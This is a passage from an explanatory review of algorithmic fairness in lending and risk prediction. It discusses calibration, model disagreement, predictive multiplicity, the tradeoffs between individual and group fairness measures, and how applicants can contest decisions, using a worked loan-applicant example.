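Supporters often say that a score then "means the same thing" for everyone. Hu (2024) denies this in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*. In Hu's invented example, a 20-year-old white woman called Emily gets a risk score of 8, which should correspond to an 80% risk. The table gives the actual rates among people who score 8 in some of the groups she belongs to.

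| Emily's group | Rate among people who score 8 |
| --- | --- |
| White people | 80% |
| 20-year-olds | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women | 65% |
| White 20-year-old women | 70% |

The scores are calibrated by race, by age, and by race and age together, but not by sex. Anyone who reads Emily's 8 as an 80% risk is assuming that her sex doesn't matter. Calibration for every possible group would remove the problem, but Hu points out that only a perfect predictor could achieve it. With any other predictor, someone could put all the people it gets wrong into a group of their own.

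Hu also argues that solving the reference class problem wouldn't rescue calibration. A judge who knew the right group for each person could look up that group's rate and wouldn't need any assurance about what the scores mean.

One response is to require calibration for many overlapping groups at once, which computer scientists call multicalibration. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* recommends it as a way to keep a model consistent with the evidence from many reference classes. Hu accepts that this may improve predictions but not that it gives everyone's score the same meaning. Roth and colleagues, who use related methods, acknowledge that two multicalibrated models can still differ widely in their predictions for individuals.

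*Fairness and Non-Discrimination* defends a view closer to the one Hu attacks, namely that a computational procedure is non-discriminatory if its predictive values are equal across demographic groups. This could be a reasonable test of how a procedure treats groups even if Hu is right about individual scores. But Emily's scores pass the test for race and age and fail it for sex, so someone still has to decide which groups the test should cover.

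### Making two models agree

Even if nobody can discover A3's true risk, people may be able to settle disputes about it. Suppose the lender's model and a rival model are equally accurate overall but make different predictions for many people. Roth and colleagues prove that the two sides can use this disagreement to improve the models.

Suppose both models make predictions for 10,000 past borrowers whose results are known. The procedure works as follows:

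1. Choose how large a difference matters, such as 10 percentage points, and find everyone for whom the models differ by more than that.
2. Separate the people for whom the lender's model gives the higher prediction from those for whom the rival does.
3. In each of these groups, compare both models' average predictions with the share of people who actually repaid, and pick the largest error, giving more weight to larger groups.
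4. Correct that model by adding or subtracting the same amount for everyone in the group, and start again.

Suppose the lender's model gives the higher prediction for 2,000 people. It predicts that 68% of them will repay, the rival predicts 52%, and 64% actually did. The two averages are so far apart that they can't both be close to the truth. The rival has the larger error, so its predictions for all 2,000 people go up by 12 points. A model's squared error is the average of (prediction − result)², where the result is 1 for repayment and 0 for default. The correction reduces it by

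share of people in the group × correction² = 0.2 × 0.12² ≈ 0.003.

Each correction reduces one model's error by at least a certain amount, and errors can't fall below zero, so the process must end. It stops when the models differ by more than 10 points for only a small share of people. The two sides choose that share in advance. Roth and colleagues conclude that nobody has to accept two equally accurate models that disagree substantially and can't be improved. They think the problem arises because developers usually use only one type of model, such as small decision trees, and the corrected model may be a different type.

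The procedure guarantees agreement but not truth. Roth and colleagues compare a world where every day has a 50% chance of rain with one where God chose the rainy days at random before time began. The weather records would look the same in both.

The correction also doesn't guarantee a better prediction for any particular person. Suppose A3 is one of the 2,000, and the lender's model predicts 66% for A3 while the rival predicts 55%. The correction raises the rival's prediction to 67%. Both models would now approve A3, and they almost agree, but the rival's original prediction was much closer to A3's actual merit of 57.

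Roth and colleagues also discuss Kasey, who is among the 1% of people for whom two models still disagree after the procedure has brought their predictions within one percentage point of each other for everyone else. They admit that they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability. They suggest that, because such cases are rare, a decision-maker could send them to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction favours the person.

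Reaching that level of agreement could take an enormous amount of data. If α is the share of people who may remain in dispute and ε is the difference that matters, the number of records that is certain to be enough grows in proportion to

1 / (α³ε²).

Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, this is ten billion records when α and ε are both 1%, and 800,000 when α is 5% and ε is 10 percentage points. Fewer may well be enough in practice, and Roth and colleagues stress that the number doesn't grow with the complexity of the models. The records must be ones that neither side used to build its model. If a lender has always refused people like A3, it has no results that could show either model to be wrong about them.

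Two models' predictions for a person can be close enough to count as agreement and still fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes an extension by Du and colleagues that makes the models agree on the best action for each person as well as on the prediction.

### When four models approve and six refuse

Most lenders will not go through this procedure. They train a model, check that it performs well and use it. A different random starting point or a slightly different setting would often have produced another model that performs just as well but gives some applicants a different answer. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

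Freiesleben and colleagues prove what it implies for one person. Suppose the lender's development process could have produced many models, all with equal support from the data and from the developers' knowledge, and that 40% of them approve A3 and 60% refuse. The theorem is

P(a randomly drawn model is wrong about A3) ≥ min{P(it approves A3), P(it refuses A3)}.

The proof has two cases. If A3 should get the loan, the 60% of models that refuse are wrong. If A3 should be refused, the 40% that approve are wrong. Either way, a randomly drawn model has at least a 40% chance of being wrong.

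The "correct" answer here depends on whether the true repayment rate among people with A3's features is above the lender's cut-off. The theorem therefore relies on the lender's choice of features to settle the reference class problem. It also assumes that the features are recorded accurately and that the lender's model is in effect a random draw from the possible ones. If the lender has good reason to think its model is better than the others, the bound doesn't apply.

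In practice, an auditor would train a limited number of models and count their decisions. If four out of ten approve A3, the estimate is 0.4, but ten models are too few for a precise figure. Small sets also tend to give estimates that are too low. If exactly half of all possible models approved A3, estimates from sets of ten would average about 0.38 instead of 0.5.

More importantly, the theorem doesn't show that this refusal was wrong. A3's merit is 57, so refusal is correct, and the 40% of models that would have approved the loan are wrong. The lender happened to draw one of the others. The bound would be the same if the lender had approved A3, so nobody can use it to work out which way to change the decision. Even if every model agreed, that wouldn't prove the decision was right, since ten models trained on the same flawed records may all make the same mistake.

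Freiesleben and colleagues count predictive multiplicity among the kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. It seems more convincing as a reason to review the file. The strength of that reason depends on the predictions behind the split vote. If all ten predictions for A3 lie between 55% and 62%, the models all place A3 close to the cut-off, and any method will have trouble with such cases. If they range from 20% to 90%, the lender knows very little about A3 and should probably find out more before deciding.

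### How much retraining changes decisions

*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) measured this kind of instability in a large set of experiments on datasets commonly used in fairness research. It trained models on different sets of examples, as if the lender had learned from somewhat different past customers. It then measured each person's self-consistency, which is the chance that two of these models agree about that person. If six of ten models refuse A3 and four approve, 21 of the 45 possible pairs agree, so A3's self-consistency is 0.47. The lowest possible figure with ten models is 0.44, for an even split.

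For some people, the models varied so much that the decisions were effectively arbitrary. A model can perform well on average even when its decisions about a minority of people depend mostly on which examples happened to be in the training data. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis that includes the same research, describes how to address this by combining many models and making no decision about a person when the models disagree too much. A lender could then pass A3's file to a member of staff, much as Roth and colleagues suggest for Kasey.

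This chance element comes before anyone applies, unlike the variation between identical runs of a language model. A3 would therefore get the same refusal every time until the lender replaced the model.

### Whether an arbitrary refusal wrongs anyone

A3 might complain that a loan shouldn't depend on the random numbers a developer used. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that an isolated arbitrary decision generally doesn't wrong the person it affects. They consider several meanings of "arbitrary" and settle on calling a decision arbitrary when the method behind it serves the decision-maker's own aims badly. A3's complaint then becomes that the lender owes A3 a duty to pursue its own profits efficiently. A lender that uses a poor model mostly harms itself, and Creel and Hellman find it odd to claim such a duty.

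They allow for exceptions. An employer that advertises its criteria and then ignores them may wrong applicants who relied on the advert, and courts owe defendants a particular duty of accuracy. Refusing someone because of their race is also wrong, but not because it is arbitrary, since using race can sometimes help a lender make money.

A3's refusal may not even be arbitrary in Creel and Hellman's sense. To show that it is, an applicant has to point to a method that would serve the lender better, and the other models are no more accurate than the lender's. But Roth and colleagues' result weakens this defence, because if two equally accurate models differ substantially about a large share of applicants, the lender can build a better one. A lender that knows this and does nothing is using an inferior method, although Creel and Hellman would still say that it wrongs nobody.

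The most obvious objection is that like cases should be treated alike. In Creel and Hellman's example, an algorithm picks Jane over Joe, though the two are equally good at making widgets. Creel and Hellman reply that people are alike only with respect to some purpose, so the complaint is again that the algorithm isn't very good at its task. That explains why the employer should be dissatisfied, but Joe's complaint is that he had as good a claim to the job as Jane and she got it. His complaint compares him with Jane, and it doesn't depend on how well the employer pursues its own interests.

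Training a model at random isn't necessarily a fair lottery, so it may not be enough for the employer to answer that there was only one job and Joe lost a lottery for it. If 95% of the possible models would pick Jane and only 40% would pick Joe, perhaps because his work history is unusual, two people with equal claims had very unequal chances. This would be unfair under Joseph and colleagues' definition. Creel and Hellman seem right that using an inefficient method isn't wrong in itself, but they dismiss the comparison between applicants too quickly.

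They take arbitrariness much more seriously when many organisations use the same system. As of 2021, over a third of the Fortune 100 companies used the same automated tool, HireVue, to screen candidates. Suppose A3 applies to ten lenders. If each lender draws its own model independently, and 60% of the possible models refuse A3, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If they all share one model, the chance is 60%. The average number of refusals is six in both cases, but with a shared model A3 is much more likely to be unable to borrow from anyone.

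Separate models may not be enough to prevent this, because models that learn from the same data can pick up the same accidental patterns. Creel and Hellman imagine that the few people in a dataset who attended Williams College all happened to be bad employees or to have defaulted on their loans. Every model trained on those data might then reject Williams graduates. Group measures could look acceptable even if every model rejected the same people. Creel and Hellman therefore want to make decisions less uniform, partly by adding randomness to the algorithms. That would help A3 find a lender, but it wouldn't make any single refusal easier to justify.

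### The right to be treated as an individual

Some people would object to all of these models, including perfectly stable ones, because the models assess A3 by what other borrowers did. *Differences That Make a Difference* describes an ambitious young woman whom an employer turns down because women are, on average, more likely to leave a job to raise children. She has never considered doing so, and tells the employer not to judge her by her group.

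If she means that nobody may use generalisations about her, no prediction can satisfy her. *Differences That Make a Difference* points out that people generalise just as algorithms do. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that even evidence that seems to concern only one person relies on generalisations. An interviewer who hears the woman describe her career plans has to judge from experience with other people how often such plans last. More detailed records wouldn't change this. Roth and colleagues' guarantees would hold even if each file recorded the position of every molecule in a person's body, but the model would still have to learn from other people's files what those facts predict.

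Lippert-Rasmussen has suggested a more modest demand, that decision-makers use all the relevant information reasonably available to them. A lender can meet this demand with group data, but would fail to meet it if it refused A3 on income alone and ignored a long record of repaid loans in the same file. But more information isn't always better for the applicant. Dawid warns that the more detail a forecast uses, the harder it is to check against results, so a decision-maker may reasonably prefer a few characteristics whose predictive value it can test.

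Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, also accepts generalisation and bases the requirement on respect for people's autonomy. A lender would presumably have to consider how applicants have conducted their own lives. A3's history of repaying debts reflects A3's choices in a way that the average behaviour of A3's neighbours doesn't. The young woman's complaint also makes more sense on this view, because the employer treated her future as already determined by her sex.

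Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, develops a more practical test for law enforcement. People should be able to anticipate which facts the authorities will use to predict their behaviour, and be able to avoid those facts. Applied to lending, the test would allow a lender to count missed payments, since everyone knows they matter and most people can try to avoid them. It would weigh against using postcodes, at least for people like B2 if they can't easily move. It would also rule out a penalty for attending Williams College, because no student could have known that a few earlier graduates would default.

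None of these versions requires the lender to know A3's true risk. They limit which facts it may use, or require it to consider facts it already has. Dawid suggests that a law could list the characteristics that count in decisions such as parole. A prisoner could then appeal by arguing that the list left out something important about their case, but would have to show that it mattered.

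## How individual and group measures relate

Whether making a rule fairer to groups makes it less fair to some individuals seems to depend on the group measure, though researchers often assume that it must. In the example of the eight loan applicants, dropping the postcode deduction settles B2's complaint and satisfies equal opportunity but breaks demographic parity.

### Binns's argument that the two kinds share their principles

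Binns argues that the conflict between individual and group measures comes from how people apply them, and that the principles behind them are compatible. Binns starts with the usual reason for individual measures, which is consistency, or treating like cases alike. As with Fleisher's two universities, consistency doesn't determine which similarities count or whether to ignore people's groups.

The usual reason for group measures is egalitarian. Binns focuses on luck egalitarianism, which holds that people shouldn't be worse off because of circumstances beyond their control. A similarity metric can also include this idea. If two applicants have the same exam score but one took the exam in a second language, a college can count that applicant as better qualified.

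Binns argues that a model assessed with individual measures still generalises from earlier people with the same features, so in effect it sorts people into very small groups. This is a reply to anyone who prefers individual measures because they seem to judge each person separately.

What divides people, according to Binns, is their explanation of why groups differ. Each explanation has a suitable measure of both kinds:

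| Why the groups differ | Individual measure | Group measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal choices | Similarity of the features as recorded | Calibration within each group |
| Unjust circumstances | Similarity after an adjustment for group | Demographic parity |

Suppose a college concludes that adversity lowers one group's scores on an entrance test by an average of 100 points. It can treat a 1500 from someone in that group as equal to a 1600 from anyone else, or it can aim for equal admission rates. The familiar conflict appears when people compare the individual measure in the first row with the group measure in the second. Two group measures can conflict for the same reason. In the dispute over COMPAS, equal false positive rates and calibration turned out to be incompatible.

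On this view, the man who lost an interview to women with similar qualifications has to dispute the employer's explanation of the imbalance. If women face obstacles that lower their recorded qualifications, the women who got interviews were better candidates than they looked on paper.

### Agreeing about the cause but not about the person

The 2026 review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* gives a short proof that seems to contradict Binns. Suppose a lender's scores are distributed differently in groups A and B, and the lender wants to change them as little as possible so that the distributions match. Except in special cases, such as giving everyone the same score, the change has to depend on group. A score of 58, for example, might become one number for members of A and another for members of B. Two applicants with that score, one from each group, were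 at distance zero but are now treated differently, which breaks the similarity condition however large L is.

Binns can answer that the proof uses the original scores to measure the distance between applicants. If a 58 in group B reflects the same ability as a 62 in group A, the two applicants who scored 58 differ in ability. The proof then shows only that parity conflicts with an unadjusted metric, which the table already implies.

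A better objection is that people can agree about the cause and still disagree about who should get a loan. Suppose everyone accepts that unequal pay lowered the merit of each member of B by four points. If the lender adds those points and drops the postcode deduction, it approves three of the original four applicants from B and two of the four from A. Demographic parity, which Binns pairs with the same explanation, still fails. To satisfy it without rejecting anyone it had approved, the lender would have to approve A3, who has no claim to a loan under the adjusted metric.

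An adjustment that is correct on average can also be wrong for every applicant in a group. If half of the group lost 200 points to adversity and the other half lost nothing, adding 100 points to everybody's score gives the first half too little and the second half too much. The applicants who lost 200 points have a complaint that equal admission rates don't show.

Binns seems right that individual and group measures needn't reflect conflicting principles, but measures based on the same principle can still give different results for a particular person.

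### What happened when researchers enforced a group measure

Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference for Individual Fairness*, tested whether correcting a model for groups makes it treat similar people less similarly. Their audit starts from one person's record x₀ and changes it in small steps, each in the direction that most increases

loss(x) − λ × distance(x, x₀)².

The loss measures how wrong the model's prediction is. For each real person, the auditor searches for a similar, imaginary person with a high loss. The metric gives no weight to differences that predict sex or race, so the two people can differ freely in those ways. The auditor then divides the imaginary person's loss by the real person's and averages this ratio over everyone. A model fails if the average is reliably above 1.25, a limit that Maity and colleagues adapted from the American four-fifths rule.

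They applied the audit to four models that predict high incomes from the Adult census records. None of the models used sex or race as a feature. The table gives averages over ten repetitions. Each gap between groups is the average of the differences in true and false positive rates, in percentage points. The loss ratio is a cautious estimate, taken from the lower end of a confidence interval.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Gap by sex | Gap by race | Loss ratio |
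| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 81.7% | 15.1 | 6.1 | 3.68 |
| Features linked to sex and race filtered out | 82.5% | 14.7 | 5.3 | 1.66 |
| Corrected for groups | 80.0% | 0.1 | 2.7 | 5.71 |
| Corrected for individuals | 76.5% | 7.4 | 4.8 | 1.02 |

The group correction almost removed the gap between men and women but raised the loss ratio from 3.68 to 5.71. A ratio of losses can be large because the original loss was tiny, but a version of the ratio that counts wrong predictions also rose, from 2.26 to 3.28. Maity and colleagues suspect that the correction balances the groups' results by treating similar members of different groups differently. Since the model wasn't given sex or race, it would have had to do this through proxies.

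These results don't fit well with Binns's argument. The metric disregards differences associated with sex and race, and Binns links equal error rates to the belief that such differences are unjust. The two measures should therefore be compatible, but enforcing one worsened the results on the other.

However, individual and group measures don't always conflict. The individual correction passed the audit and also halved the gap by sex. Its training used the same kind of metric as the audit, which partly explains its ratio of 1.02. On the COMPAS data, the group correction slightly improved the individual result, but the model still failed the audit every time.

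Wang, Wang and Liu (2022), in *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints*, help to explain which people a group correction affects. They ask how a model's prediction for applicant j would change if one past customer i were missing from the training data. When developers add a penalty for unequal average scores, each customer affects j partly through accuracy and partly through the penalty. With two groups, the second effect of including customer i is approximately

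change in j's score = −λ × (η / n) × αᵢ × Θ(i, j).

Here λ is the weight of the penalty, η is the size of a training step and n is the number of past customers. The sign αᵢ is +1 if i belongs to the group with the higher average score and −1 otherwise. Θ(i, j) measures how much training on i changes the prediction for j, and it is usually large when the model treats the two as similar.

The formula contains i's group but not j's, so past customers from the favoured group lower the scores of everyone who resembles them, while those from the other group raise them. In the loan example, the favoured group is A, which has the higher average score. B3 belongs to B but lives in the north, like nearly everyone in A, so a penalty meant to help B could lower B3's score. A5, who belongs to A but lives in the south, could gain.

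Wang and colleagues used these influences to choose training data. On the Adult records, they discarded the examples with the least influence on the penalty and got the best balance of accuracy and parity when they kept only 20% to 40% of the data. When they kept less than 10%, the gap between groups grew again. An influence score measures how much a past customer affects the model, so a high score doesn't mean that anyone treated that customer unfairly.

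Developers now often pursue both kinds of fairness at once. The 2026 review covers 16 works on the subject, and the most common approach is to train a model to minimise

prediction error + λ₁ × group unfairness + λ₂ × individual unfairness.

Some choices of the two weights improve both kinds of fairness, but the review finds little guidance on how to choose them. It also finds that the experiments rely heavily on a few datasets, mainly Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, so nobody knows how large the conflict usually is in practice.

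### Treating similar groups similarly

Another possibility is that individual measures add little to a well-chosen group measure. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, argues for this by comparing Dwork and colleagues' condition with a group measure called base rate tracking. For two groups of borrowers, it requires

average score in A − average score in B = repayment rate in A − repayment rate in B.

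Eva splits this equation into two conditions. The gap in scores must be no larger than the gap in repayment rates, and it must be no smaller. The first is Dwork and colleagues' condition applied to groups, because the difference in treatment can't exceed the difference between the groups. The second also has an individual counterpart, which requires that people who differ be treated differently. Dwork and colleagues don't require this, but Eva finds it at least as compelling as their condition. For example, if women reoffend much less than men, it is unfair to give women and men similar risk scores.

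The loan example shows that the direction of the gaps between groups matters as well as their size. If merit is the percentage chance of repaying, the lender should expect 58.75% of A and 61% of B to repay. The average scores are 58.75 in A and 56.5 in B. Both gaps are 2.25 points, so an auditor who looks only at their size would pass the lender on both halves, even though A has the higher average score and B has the higher expected repayment rate. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, stress that base rate tracking also requires the gaps to have the same direction. The lender fails this requirement because A's average score is exactly right and B's is 4.5 points too low.

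The individual condition limits the gap between groups. If A1 is paired with B1, A2 with B2, and so on, the merit gaps within the pairs are 5, 1, 4 and 1, which average 2.75. If the scores in each pair differ by no more than the merits do, the groups' average scores can't differ by more than 2.75 points. Dwork and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to show that treating similar people similarly leads to near-parity when the groups are alike. But Eva's base rate tracking allows a gap of only 2.25 points, so a rule can satisfy the individual condition and still violate base rate tracking.

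Eva prefers the group version mainly because it needs no similarity metric. Suppose developers build the metric by training a second model to find which features predict repayment. Somebody then has to check that the second model is fair. If they use the similarity condition, they need another metric, which needs its own check, and so on. If they use a different test, they have to explain why that test isn't enough for the first model. Equally accurate models can also produce quite different metrics, with no principled way to choose between them.

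This is a good argument against learning a metric purely from predictions. It is weaker if a regulator sets the metric, as Dwork and colleagues propose. Base rate tracking also relies on judgement, because someone has to choose the groups and trust the recorded outcomes.

Eva claims that base rate tracking, together with other group measures, diagnoses unfairness at least as well as the individual condition in the cases that condition was designed for. However, an auditor can't always require several group measures at once. Let μ be a group's repayment rate, f⁺ the average score of its members who default, and f⁻ the average amount by which the scores of those who repay fall short of 1. Stewart and colleagues show that

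average score − μ = f⁺ − μ(f⁺ + f⁻).

Base rate tracking requires the left-hand side to be the same in every group. Equalised odds, in the version used here, requires f⁺ and f⁻ to be the same in every group. Both can hold only if the groups repay at equal rates (μ is the same in every group) or the lender's predictions are perfect (f⁺ and f⁻ are both zero).

Even when all these measures are compatible, they can miss serious mistreatment. Suppose groups A and B have the same mix of merits and the same mix of left- and right-handed people. A lender scores right-handed applicants accurately but gives every left-handed applicant a score of 58, the average merit of left-handed people. Its scores are calibrated in both groups, track the repayment rates and produce equal error rates. Yet it refuses a left-handed applicant with a merit of 75 and approves a right-handed one with a merit of 61. A single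 pair of applicants is enough to show that the lender violates the individual condition, since a left-handed and a right-handed applicant who both have a merit of 75 get different scores.

### An index with a part for groups

Speicher and colleagues try to put both kinds of unfairness on one scale, using a formula that economists use for inequality of income. In place of income, each person has a "benefit":

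benefit = decision − qualification + 1,

where approval and being qualified each count as 1. People who get what they deserve have a benefit of 1. An unqualified person with a loan has 2, and a qualified person without one has 0. If μ now stands for the average benefit of n people, the index with exponent 2 is

index = (1 / 2n) Σ [(benefit / μ)² − 1].

The index is zero when everyone has the same benefit. Under the lender's original rule, B2 has a benefit of 0 and the other seven applicants have 1, so the mean benefit μ is 7/8. Seven of the squared ratios of benefit to μ are 64/49 and one is zero, which gives an index of 1/14, or about 0.071.

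The index is the exact sum of a between-group part and a within-group part. To calculate the between-group part, the auditor replaces each person's benefit with their group's average, which is 1 in A and 3/4 in B, and recalculates the index. The result is 1/98, one seventh of the total. The other six sevenths come from differences within group B, where B2 has a smaller benefit than the other three.

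Approving B2 would reduce both parts to zero. But suppose there are five qualified applicants and the lender can fund at most four loans. The lowest possible total is then 1/14, which the lender reaches by giving all four loans to qualified people. To make the groups' average benefits equal, it has to approve exactly one more person in B than in A, which means making one loan or three. The lowest total under this constraint comes from making three loans and refusing one qualified person in each group. The part between groups falls to zero, but the total rises from 1/14 to 1/6.

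In general, if a lender switches from the available rule with the lowest total to one with a smaller part between groups, the total can't fall, so the part within groups must grow by at least as much as the part between groups shrinks. Speicher and colleagues also saw this in the COMPAS data when they made false negative rates more equal between white and non-white defendants. Inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily as the researchers tightened the requirement, and for part of the range the total rose as well.

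Group corrections may also address only a small share of total unfairness. For one model on the COMPAS data, the index peaked at about 0.6, while the part between groups defined by race and sex never exceeded about 0.01.

Researchers still use the index. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues listed it in 2026 as one of three prominent individual measures, along with the similarity condition and consistency. That label is somewhat misleading, because the index depends only on how many people have each benefit. If the lender drops the deduction and uses a cut-off of 62, B3 loses a loan and B2 gains one, but the index is still 1/14. Each person's term in the sum is also a poor indication of whether the lender treated them wrongly. With the deduction, B2's term is negative, and the terms for the seven people whom the lender treated correctly are positive. B2's benefit of 0 does describe B2's own case,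 but it shows only that the lender refused a qualified person.

Worse decisions can also score as fairer on the index. Suppose 100 applicants have identical files and 10 of them would repay. Refusing them all is wrong about 10 people and gives an index of 0.056, while approving them all is wrong about 90 but gives 0.012, which would seem fairer. The index is lower because approving everyone raises the average benefit, and the same differences are smaller relative to that average.

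### Smaller and smaller groups

The auditor could easily have protected left-handed applicants if it had thought to compare them with right-handed ones. This suggests that auditors might move from group fairness to individual fairness by checking more and more subgroups. Suppose 100 men and 100 women from each of two groups, A and B, apply for loans. The lender approves all the men in A, all the women in B and nobody else. Half of each sex and half of each group get loans, so parity holds for sex and for group separately. Kearns, Neel and colleagues named this pattern "fairness gerrymandering" in 2017 and proposed checking combinations of attributes too.

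Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in the same year, does the same for calibration.

In the index of Speicher and colleagues, splitting groups into smaller ones can never reduce the between-group part. For the eight applicants, that part is 14% of the total when the groups are A and B. Splitting those groups by postcode raises it to 24%, and splitting them again by qualification raises it to 43%. When each person is a separate group, it reaches 100%, and the group measure equals the individual one.

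An auditor checking calibration runs out of data long before that. Suppose a lender has records of a million past borrowers, and the true repayment rate is 50% in every group. The table shows what happens if the auditor divides the borrowers by yes-or-no features that each split every group in half.

| Features used | Number of groups | Borrowers per group | Margin of error for the repayment rate |
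| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 | ±0.1 points |
| 5 | 32 | 31,250 | ±0.6 points |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 977 | ±3 points |
| 15 | 32,768 | about 31 | ±18 points |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 1 | no useful estimate |

With 15 features, an auditor couldn't reliably tell whether a score of 60% was right for a group or 10 points too high. Testing many groups also produces false alarms, and at the usual 5% significance level, about 51 of the 1,024 groups would appear to have a problem by chance alone. A standard strict enough to prevent this would widen the margin of error from 3 points to about 6.5.

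Auditors can reduce the problem by ignoring tiny groups or by multiplying each group's gap by its share of the population. Both methods make sense for finding patterns, but they work by giving small groups less weight. In a population of a million, even the worst possible treatment of one person would then count for at most a millionth.

Calibration for groups of one would require perfect foresight, which more data wouldn't provide. Demographic parity between groups of one would require giving everybody the same decision. Equal opportunity would require a lender to approve every qualified applicant or none of them. A lender with five qualified applicants and money for four loans could satisfy it only by refusing all five.

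## What one person can prove about a decision

An auditor in the loan example can read all the files and rerun the lender's rule, but B2 knows only the decision, a few facts about B2's own finances and perhaps a sentence of explanation from the lender. B2's complaint may fail because the lender holds the evidence, or because the evidence, once B2 has it, proves less than it seems to.

### Four levels of error

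Freiesleben and colleagues want people to be able to hold a lender to its own standards. The lender aims to lend to people who will repay, and it has accepted some risk of error by choosing a cut-off. If B2 can show that the refusal conflicts with these commitments, the lender should reverse it, and nobody has to argue about whether the commitments are good. The researchers expect most disputes to end in negotiation rather than in court, and this approach suits those disputes.

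They describe four levels of error, with the strongest grounds for reversal at the top:

| Level | What is wrong with a refusal |
| --- | --- |
| Normative contestability | The person would have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | The repayment rate among people with the same features is above the lender's cut-off |
| Somewhere contestability | The rule gives a wrong decision for this person or for somebody similar |
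| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for this person or for somebody similar, even if every decision is right |

A refused applicant usually can't reach the top level, because nobody can observe whether they would have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues imagine an applicant with a hopeless record who would later have won the lottery and repaid the loan. Refusing that person was a mistake, but no evidence available at the time could have shown it.

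The epistemic level is more practical. If merit is the repayment rate among people with the same features, B2's rate of 64% is above the 60% cut-off, so the lender's refusal fails at this level. However, B2 would have difficulty proving the 64%.

### What a similar applicant's loan proves

B2's comparator could be a real applicant, such as A2, or an imaginary one that the lender constructs. In the second case, the lender gives what researchers call a counterfactual explanation, which describes an applicant who differs from B2 as little as possible but gets the opposite decision, for example someone with a slightly higher income. Despite the name, this requires only rerunning the decision rule, not a causal model of anyone's life.

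Freiesleben and colleagues assume, in the complainant's favor, that the two applicants are similar enough to deserve the same decision. The lender approved one and refused the other, so at least one decision is wrong, but the mistake may be the approval.

The paper illustrates this with an invented model and a cut-off of 50%. When an applicant's true chance of repaying is below 50%, the model doubles it. An applicant with a true chance of 20% gets a prediction of 40%, and the lender refuses. A similar applicant with a true chance of 26% gets a prediction of 52% and a loan. (The paper uses 25%, but doubling that gives exactly 50%, which isn't above the cut-off.) The lender should have refused both. The applicant with 20% has found a real error in the rule, but it favoured the other applicant.

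An applicant can prove even less with some explanations. Above a true chance of 50%, the same model's predictions fall as the true chance rises, so someone with a 55% chance gets a prediction of 90% and someone with a 65% chance gets 70%. An applicant who learns that a better record would lower their score has good reason to distrust the model. But the lender correctly approves both people, even though their predicted probabilities are wrong.

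Such faults are easy to find in real data. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a large decision tree on German credit records. The tree refused one applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 marks but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. That seems absurd, but it doesn't show that the applicant should have had the smaller loan. The tree was right in 68% of test cases, and since 70% of the people in the data were good risks, approving everybody would have done slightly better.

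The argument seems correct about mistakes, but comparisons are still useful. A2 and B2 form an evidence set, which proves that the lender treated B2 unfairly. It doesn't prove that B2 should have a loan, because the lender could also remove the unfairness by taking A2's loan away. B2 could therefore prove unfairness without being able to prove a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside complaints about discrimination, and their levels rank only the evidence that a decision was mistaken.

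The comparison may help an applicant in a negotiation more than it logically should. The lender has to either defend A2's loan, in which case B2 deserves one too, or admit that A2's loan was an error. Many lenders would probably rather approve B2. But the applicant with a 20% chance could apply the same pressure, and a lender that gave in would make a second bad loan.

### Wrong records and overlooked facts

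C, whose file contains a stranger's default, does not need another applicant for comparison. C has to find out what the file says, prove that the default belongs to someone else, and have the lender rerun its model on the corrected file. The score then rises from 40 to 70, which changes the decision.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this is enough for the epistemic level if the model itself is correct. That is a strong assumption, but the lender can hardly reject it without questioning the model it relies on for everyone else. An error that doesn't change the decision gives no grounds for reversal, though C would still want it removed. The main obstacle is that people usually know only the facts they supplied. Lenders add others from their own databases and from public records, and these are the most likely to be about someone else with the same name.

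The file may also be accurate but leave out something important. Freiesleben and colleagues call such missing information "overruling evidence." If software flags a student for cheating, for example, the student can produce early drafts and handwritten notes that the software did not use. The accusation may have been reasonable given the recorded features, but it no longer is once the professor has seen the drafts and notes.

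They support this with a theorem that the expected number of wrong decisions can't rise when a decision-maker with perfect probabilities uses more evidence. As stated, this is guaranteed only for a cut-off of 50%. Suppose 200 applicants each have a 62% chance of repaying, based on their recorded features. A lender with a cut-off of 60% approves them all and can expect 76 defaults. It then learns about their savings, and with that information 100 of them have a 66% chance and the other 100 have a 58% chance. If it now refuses the second group, it can expect to turn away 58 people who would have repaid and to see 34 defaults among the others, which makes 92 wrong decisions instead of 76.

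The lender is still better off by its own standards. A cut-off of 60% implies that a default costs it one and a half times as much as losing a good customer. With errors weighted that way, their total cost falls from 114 to 109. Considering extra evidence therefore still reduces the costs the lender cares about, but it may increase the number of people the lender misjudges.

The theorem also assumes that the lender sees the additional facts about everybody, but people who appeal will mention only the facts that help them. If savings would raise A3's chance of repaying from 57% to 75%, A3 will send in a bank statement, but someone whose chance would drop to 40% won't. The lender has no model for evidence it has never collected, so applicants have to explain why their evidence matters and by how much. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to turn into a negotiation, which probably favours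 skilled negotiators.

They also accept disagreement among equally accurate models as grounds for reversing a decision, but such disagreement is a better reason to review the decision than to reverse it.

### Letting people question the model

How much a person has to prove with an explanation depends on what they are asking for. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish evidence that justifies overturning a decision from weaker evidence that justifies only a review. They require the weaker kind, which means showing a serious possibility of error. By that standard, the right counterfactual explanation can be quite useful.

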